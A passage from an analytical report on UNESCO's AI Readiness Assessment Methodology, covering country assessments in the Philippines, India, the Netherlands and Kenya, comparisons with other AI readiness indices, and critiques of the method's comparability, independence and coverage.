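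The delay also affected the finding on coordination. UNESCO recommended an inter-agency body, created by executive order, to coordinate the departments' AI programmes. By the time the report came out, the president had already told DOST to write a single strategy to replace the two existing ones. This removes the duplication but leaves DOST, one of the two rival departments, in charge, so there may still be a case for the inter-agency body.

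UNESCO also proposed a National AI Research Fund so that the country could develop its own AI instead of only buying it from abroad. The other proposals in the column include light regulation, incentives for companies to share data, and research into what AI ethics means in a Filipino context. The reading problem is probably the most serious finding, but the column contains no specific remedy for it.

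UNESCO does not rank countries, but the discussion at the launch was about how the Philippines ranked. UNESCO's expert Mark Manantan told reporters that the Philippines had yet to get its "house in order" and was "kind of left behind" in Southeast Asia, although he added that he wouldn't call it "running behind". He said that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam were already testing AI solutions. DOST's secretary, Renato Solidum, placed the Philippines in the middle or slightly above.

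BusinessWorld's *PHL has yet to have its house in order for AI adoption* (2025) mentions a market research ranking in which the Philippines came 11th of 38 countries but fourth from last in Asia-Pacific. This fits both views, since Solidum was comparing the Philippines with many countries and Manantan was comparing it with its neighbours.

DOST plans to use the findings in the national AI strategy and then work with UNESCO on the Ethical Impact Assessment. Solidum also said the department was looking to invest over ₱9.9 billion in AI projects, but DOST does not present this investment as a response to the report.

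### India

UNESCO's South Asia office held five consultations in India, two in New Delhi and one each in Bangalore, Hyderabad and Guwahati. Its partners were the IndiaAI Mission (the government's AI programme) and the law firm Ikigai Law. The Bangalore consultation took place over two days in January 2025, at a technology institute and an office of the industry association NASSCOM, according to Adda247's *UNESCO and MeitY Partner on AI Readiness Assessment in India*. The government's press office, PIB (2025), announced that more than 200 experts from government, universities and industry attended the last consultation, on 3 June 2025.

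The organisers expected to finish the report by the end of 2025. UNESCO and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology launched it in February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* puts the total number of people consulted at more than 600. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the work, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*.

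UNESCO found that India had strong AI talent and political momentum, but that its mix of general laws, sector-specific standards and voluntary guidelines was still evolving. TelecomLive's *UNESCO flags inclusion, governance gaps in India’s AI readiness* reports that participants supported the government's principles-based approach but wanted a clearer review of regulatory gaps. They also asked for better coordination between the central government and the states.

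India's smaller cities lagged in awareness of AI and access to schemes that provide computing power, according to Outlook Business' *Tier II and III cities lag in AI awareness*. The consultations were also skewed towards large cities, with four of the five held in three of the country's largest. UNESCO recommended mandatory, routine AI training for public employees. It also proposed a national platform to help workers whose jobs AI disrupts, according to Outlook Business' *AI Report Flags Job Disruption Risks, Recommends National Workforce Transition Platform*.

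Before the report was finished, Abhishek Singh, the head of the IndiaAI Mission, said that the exercise was meant to promote innovation, with light regulation focused on preventing harm to users. The participants may have had good reasons to support the government's approach, but their agreement is less informative because an organiser had already announced the preferred answer.

### Elsewhere in Asia

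In Indonesia, UNESCO found a need for nine million additional technology workers by 2030. Thailand hosted UNESCO's Global Forum in Bangkok in June 2025.

Bangladesh worked with UNDP, which posted its *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* in November 2025. The government's ICT division had put a draft online by May, so people not invited to a workshop could read it months before the final version. Kazakhstan launched its assessment only in May 2026.

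### The Netherlands

The Netherlands was the first European country to complete the assessment. It is a voluntary questionnaire and adds nothing to the legal duties the country already had under the EU's AI Act.

One likely reason for taking part is that the RAM covers more than the AI Act does. A country can comply fully with the Act and still spend too little on research or have too few women in computing. Another likely reason is influence, since Tom Barbereau, who led the research, said that other countries had asked through UNESCO how to apply the method.

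The Ministry of Education, Culture and Science and the Ministry of the Interior commissioned TNO, a Dutch applied research institute. The education ministry also represents the Netherlands at UNESCO, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. The interior ministry shares responsibility for AI policy with the ministries of economic affairs and justice.

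TNO collected and analysed data on about a hundred indicators and drew on its earlier research into digital policy. In 2024, it held two workshops with experts from government, universities, business and civil society to discuss the results and develop recommendations.

TNO Vector's *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI* (2025) attributes the country's strong position to robust legislation, transparency and early investment. The RAM has no score, so "scores well" must refer to other measures. TNO mentions above-average results in the UN's e-government indexes and in rankings of cybersecurity and investment in AI research. The EU deserves part of the credit for the legislation, since the AI Act applies in every member state.

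TNO also praises the Dutch algorithm register, a public list of algorithms used by government bodies, and says it strengthens public trust in AI. This is plausible, but an assessment at a single point in time cannot show that the register increased that trust.

TNO's summary contains little criticism. It describes the Netherlands as not "ready" yet but names no specific failing, and it reduces the recommendations to a need for "continuous attention" to AI governance, which is so general that almost any government could claim to be following it.

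In Boekman's *Van praktijk naar beleid*, two advisers at the Dutch Council for Culture write that the education and culture ministry, which co-commissioned the assessment, had no explicit policy on AI and culture. Culture is one of the Recommendation's policy areas. However, the advisers add that the ministry does take part in programmes that involve AI, and that several ministries share questions such as copyright.

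### When a country pays for its own assessment

The Dutch ministries chose an institute that already knew the country's policies and had years of research to draw on. They did not have to wait for a donor or for UNESCO to hire a consultant. The expertise also stays in the country, which makes the assessment easier to repeat.

The drawback is that the Dutch government commissioned an assessment of itself. TNO describes its position as independent, but it regularly works for the government. TNO also took part in the expert consultations, where one of its researchers suggested TNO projects, including the language model GPT-NL, as ways to build on the recommendations.

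The consultation was also narrow. TNO lists only one civil society organisation, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. It lists the employers' federation but no trade union. By contrast, India and Chile both consulted hundreds of people.

Outside funding does not guarantee an independent assessment, as the roles of the NCRST in Namibia and the IndiaAI Mission in India show. Who writes and presents the report probably matters more than who pays for it. In the Philippines, UNESCO's expert presented the findings and criticised the country in front of reporters on the day the government received the report.

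## How the results are used, compared and criticised

UNESCO publishes finished country reports on a website it launched in February 2024, the Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory. According to the MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, the observatory also has country profiles, a section where outside experts contribute research and policy advice, and global statistics on AI incidents, national strategies, private investment and patent applications.

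Some reports are also available elsewhere. UNDP hosts the Bangladesh report, and in May 2026 a national contact point added the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) to the OECD's policy navigator, a database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Publication can be slow, as it was in Egypt and the Philippines.

### The Global Forums

The second Global Forum, held in Slovenia in February 2024, had few results to discuss. Chile had finished its assessment the year before, and in 2025 UNESCO still counted only ten completed reports.

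The third Forum, in Bangkok in June 2025, included what UNESCO calls a "global peer review" of the reports. UNESCO says that this review and open publication keep the assessments transparent and accountable. Reviewers from other countries could well ask questions that a national team would avoid, but they are unlikely to disagree bluntly at a diplomatic conference. The review would be more useful if UNESCO published the reviewers' comments with each report.

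Saudi Arabia co-hosted the fourth Forum in Riyadh in September 2026. The opening speeches covered in Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) were about turning shared principles into practice, not the assessments' findings. UNESCO and two research centres had invited researchers to submit papers for a workshop there. The invitation, IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026), describes the Recommendation's fifth anniversary as an opportunity to review how countries have implemented it.

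### Synthesis, revision and repeat assessments

UNESCO has said little about what the reports have in common, beyond a few paragraphs in its November 2025 submission to a UN commission. There it wrote that unclear rules on data sharing had held back AI policy, that many countries' AI and data systems left out rural people, women and speakers of local languages, and that many countries lacked technical skills. It added that weak research funding kept start-ups and laboratories from getting the talent they needed.

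These patterns are plausible, but UNESCO gives no counts and illustrates each one with only one or two countries, so it is unclear how many countries "many" refers to. The submission also goes further than the Chilean report in explaining Chile's problems, so anyone relying on these patterns should check them against the country reports.

The fuller synthesis, the revised methodology and the follow-ups that the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation is funding were still under way in November 2025. The follow-ups may consist of help with carrying out recommendations rather than second assessments, which no country appears to have completed yet. Chile would be the obvious candidate for a second assessment, because its report is three years old and the timeframes for its recommendations end in 2026.

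### Other ways to measure readiness

The British consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the best-known readiness index, the Government AI Readiness Index, which it compiles largely from existing datasets. The index measures how well prepared governments are to use AI in public services. The 2022 edition ranked 181 countries on 39 indicators, according to *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (Diallo, Smith and colleagues, 2024). Each country's overall score was the average of its scores on three pillars (government, technology, and data and infrastructure). The index gives a quick, rough picture of where a country stands, but offers its government little advice on what to do next.

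The Global Index on Responsible AI is closer to the RAM in subject, because its designers turned UNESCO's Recommendation and other international commitments into measurable indicators. The second edition covers 135 countries. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the centre, a South African think tank, hired one local expert in each country to collect evidence on policies, civil society and general conditions between November 2023 and September 2025. Each country gets a score out of 100 and a rank. The average score is about 35 overall, 55 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South.

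This index has two advantages over the RAM. First, it separates having a policy from carrying it out. The centre found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a policy framework was active. The RAM's closest equivalent, a question on efficacy, is much weaker. Second, the index produces counts. For example, 27% of countries have a framework that addresses AI's environmental effects. UNESCO asks governments almost the same question, but its 2025 submission contains no such figure.

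Some placements are surprising. Kyrgyzstan (51.64) is ahead of South Korea (47.69) and Singapore (45.21), although South Korea has a comprehensive AI statute. There may be a good explanation, since the index measures protection of rights and not technical strength, but finding it would require looking at the evidence for each country.

Two other UN bodies have their own tools. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 AI Landscape Assessments that UNDP completed between 2024 and 2026, partly because governments asked for them. Another ten are under way. Like UNESCO, UNDP does not rank the countries or give them an overall score, but it does look for patterns across them. UNESCO was still working on a similar synthesis in late 2025. UNDP warns that its 26 countries are not a representative sample, and the same would be true of the countries that volunteer for UNESCO's assessment.

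ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, published the second version of its AI readiness framework in January 2026. CADE's *ITU releases second edition of AI readiness assessment framework* says that ITU started from real AI projects and consulted 88 experts from 38 countries. The framework has six factors: data, infrastructure, skills, research and innovation, standards, and sandboxes for experiments. ITU divides these into 13 dimensions with metrics that countries or companies can use to assess themselves, but it does not intend the framework as a ranking. It is also piloting a toolkit that generates recommendations.

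| Measure | Who supplies the answers | What it covers | Score or rank | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAM | A national team that includes officials, often with a consultant | Law, society, research, economy and infrastructure | Neither | Deciding what one country should change |
| Government AI Readiness Index | Oxford Insights, largely from existing datasets | Government, technology, data and infrastructure | Both | Seeing roughly where a country stands |
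| Global Index on Responsible AI | One local expert per country | Policies that protect people, and whether governments carry them out | Both | Holding governments to their commitments |
| AI Landscape Assessment | UNDP, partly in response to government demand | How AI is entering public services and markets | No rank or overall score | Managing AI that is already in use |
| ITU framework | Countries or companies themselves | Six factors needed to build and expand AI projects | Metrics, but no ranking | Finding out what is holding projects back |

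A small government could easily receive requests from three UN agencies to assess its AI readiness, so more countries should probably insist on a joint exercise like the one in Trinidad and Tobago.

### Kenya in two indices and one assessment

A score and an assessment can describe the same country very differently, as Kenya's case shows. In the 2022 Oxford Insights index, Kenya scored 40.36 and ranked 90th in the world and sixth in Africa. In the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, it scored 39.53, ranking third in Africa and a little above the global average. The two scores are nearly identical only by coincidence, because the first index covers a government's capacity to use AI and the second covers the protection of people from its harms.

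Kenya's pillar scores in the Oxford Insights index were 40.36 for government, 28.76 for technology and 51.95 for data and infrastructure. A minister with only these figures would conclude that infrastructure was Kenya's strength and that the technology sector needed help first.

UNESCO's assessment suggests a different priority, because it found that rural areas are far less connected than cities and that most data centres are in Nairobi. Both descriptions can be correct, since the Oxford Insights pillar combines many national figures, including some on data, and a decent national figure can hide a large gap between the capital and the countryside. But a government that wanted to bring AI to rural clinics or schools would learn much more from UNESCO's separate urban and rural figures than from the pillar's score of 51.95.

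The assessment also has gaps. Kenya's connectivity figures do not show whether it is ahead of or behind its neighbours. The Global Center on AI Governance found documented cases of "unacceptable-risk AI" in Kenya, but the RAM has no question about such cases.

### Comparing countries and years

Some objections to the RAM or similar tools come from published critics, such as Amugongo, who wrote about Namibia's report, and Diallo and colleagues, who wrote about readiness indices. Others, such as the lack of a scoring rubric, are based on the questionnaire itself.

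UNESCO says it does not aim to rank countries, but the foreword to the 2023 methodology also promises "comparative information for countries to learn from each other". That promise is hard to keep without fixed rules for answering the questions. Suppose two countries each have an AI strategy with a single paragraph on ethics. One team might record that its country's strategy has an ethical component, while the other might decide that a paragraph is not enough. Repeat assessments have the same problem, because a second consultant might answer yes where the first answered no even if the country has not changed.

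*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter method than UNESCO's to compare the policies of the European Union and seven countries, including India. Each criterion has an ordered set of levels, and scorers must cite the legal or policy provision that supports each score. The paper also records the cutoff date and any missing evidence. The method measures only what policies provide on paper, and applying it to more than 70 countries would take a lot of work.

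The RAM's most serious weakness is probably that it doesn't define what counts as a yes, which is also one of its easiest problems to fix. Defining this for even the twenty most important questions would make the reports much easier to compare. UNESCO could do so without adding up the answers, so it could still argue that scores distract governments from their actual problems. The talk of rankings at the launch in Manila supports that argument.

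### Governments that help assess themselves

According to Índice Latam, public-sector participants fill in the questionnaire, and workshops then add information from companies and civil society. UNESCO depends on officials for much of the information, and the workshops give others a chance to correct what they report.

However, people in a workshop can only correct what they know about. The Global Center found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of the 135 countries it studied. The RAM has no questions about misuse, and a ministry is unlikely to volunteer the information.

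The Global Center avoids this conflict of interest by hiring one outside expert per country, but its results then depend heavily on one person's judgement, whereas the RAM draws on more people. UNESCO could keep the national team and have someone outside government answer the questions about the state's own use of AI.

### Missing and outdated statistics

Diallo and colleagues object to how global indices treat African countries, using the 2022 Oxford Insights index as their main example. Its open data indicator relied on the Global Data Barometer, which covered only 23 of the African Union's 55 members. Countries without data received a zero, the same score as the worst possible performance. The index's engineering education indicator relied on a university ranking that included African universities only from South Africa and Egypt.

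Part of this applies to the RAM, because UNESCO also refers teams to the Global Data Barometer and several other datasets with gaps. But a RAM team can fill a gap with local data or leave it blank, and does not have to enter a zero.

The RAM's questions about laws and strategies also help to find what international indices miss. The 2021 edition of Stanford's AI Index listed only Kenya and Tunisia as African countries that had announced AI strategies, although Mauritius had published one in 2018 and Egypt in 2019. A RAM team working in Mauritius would almost certainly have found that country's strategy. Mauritius also did well on the data and infrastructure pillar of the Oxford Insights index, while Diallo and colleagues found weaknesses in its data regulation. The RAM's eleven follow-up questions on data protection should reveal at least some weaknesses of this kind. Diallo and colleagues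 call for more qualitative assessments based on a country's laws, strategies and circumstances. The RAM is already close to this, so their criticism, on the whole, supports its use.

Bangladesh's rank of 82nd in the 2023 Oxford Insights index also doesn't show how much AI ethics is taught there. In *Bangladesh's AI Readiness*, Sultana, Samad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 computing programmes, interviewed 59 students, teachers and industry professionals, and found almost no teaching of AI ethics. The RAM includes a question on how many degree programmes offer a module on AI ethics or a related subject, so a careful team using it might find this gap. Sultana and colleagues think assessments like the RAM could be a basis for curriculum reform, but they did not study whether this has happened.

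Old data is a harder problem. Some of the questionnaire's sources date from as far back as 2018, and a country with few statisticians may have nothing newer to use.

### Generative AI and advanced models

The 2023 questionnaire does not mention generative AI, which produces text or images, and has no question about testing advanced models. These omissions are understandable, since UNESCO launched the RAM only two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They are harder to defend now that 53% of the world's population has used generative AI tools, according to the Global Center.

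Some of the existing questions still apply, such as those about a country's rules on buying AI systems, which matter whether the system is a chatbot or a program that sorts tax returns. UNESCO also encourages teams to add information that no question covers, and teams can recommend the Ethical Impact Assessment for individual systems. None of this would establish whether anyone in the country can test an advanced model before a hospital or ministry starts using it.

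Very few countries build such models, but people in almost every country use them, so countries that don't build them still need to test them. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises work by a UN scientific panel, which found that AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages. In some languages with little training data, users can also get around the safety protections more easily. The panel points to test sets developed with native speakers as a way for countries to check this themselves. The RAM covers material for training AI in indigenous languages, but it should also cover whether the systems people already use are accurate and safe in those languages.

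UNDP argues that governments often acquire AI through ordinary procurement and vendors' platforms before they have finished preparing for it, so an assessment has to identify risks and dependencies that already exist. UNDP is discussing readiness in general, not the RAM, but the point applies to any government that treats the assessment as something to finish before it starts using AI.

### No duty to act

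The RAM does not require governments to respond to its findings, so a government can hold a launch event, accept the report and then ignore it. Amugongo's complaint that Namibia's report repeated old advice is partly about this lack of obligation, since repeating a recommendation achieves little if nobody had to respond to it before.

The best defence of the voluntary approach is that a binding one would attract fewer governments and give those that took part a stronger reason to overstate their readiness. Chile's report includes deadlines and named institutions, which at least allow a journalist or member of parliament to check what happened. UNESCO could also ask every government to publish a reply within a year, accepting or rejecting each recommendation. The process would remain voluntary, but governments would find it much harder to ignore the recommendations quietly.

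### Formal evaluations

No independent evaluation of the RAM appears to be public. UNESCO says the McGovern projects include "iterative evaluation of the RAM process", which is presumably internal.

Two recent outside reviews cover UNESCO as a whole, one by MOPAN (2025), a network of governments that assesses international organisations, and one by the Joint Inspection Unit (2026), the UN system's external oversight body. The Joint Inspection Unit found that UNESCO applied its internal controls inconsistently, particularly in field operations. It also found that UNESCO had improved its evaluation practices but did not yet systematically use evaluation findings in its planning.

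These findings are relevant to the RAM, although they are not about it. Field offices run the assessments, so uneven controls could lead to uneven reports. If UNESCO commissions an evaluation of the RAM, it will also need to make sure the results reach the people revising the questionnaire.
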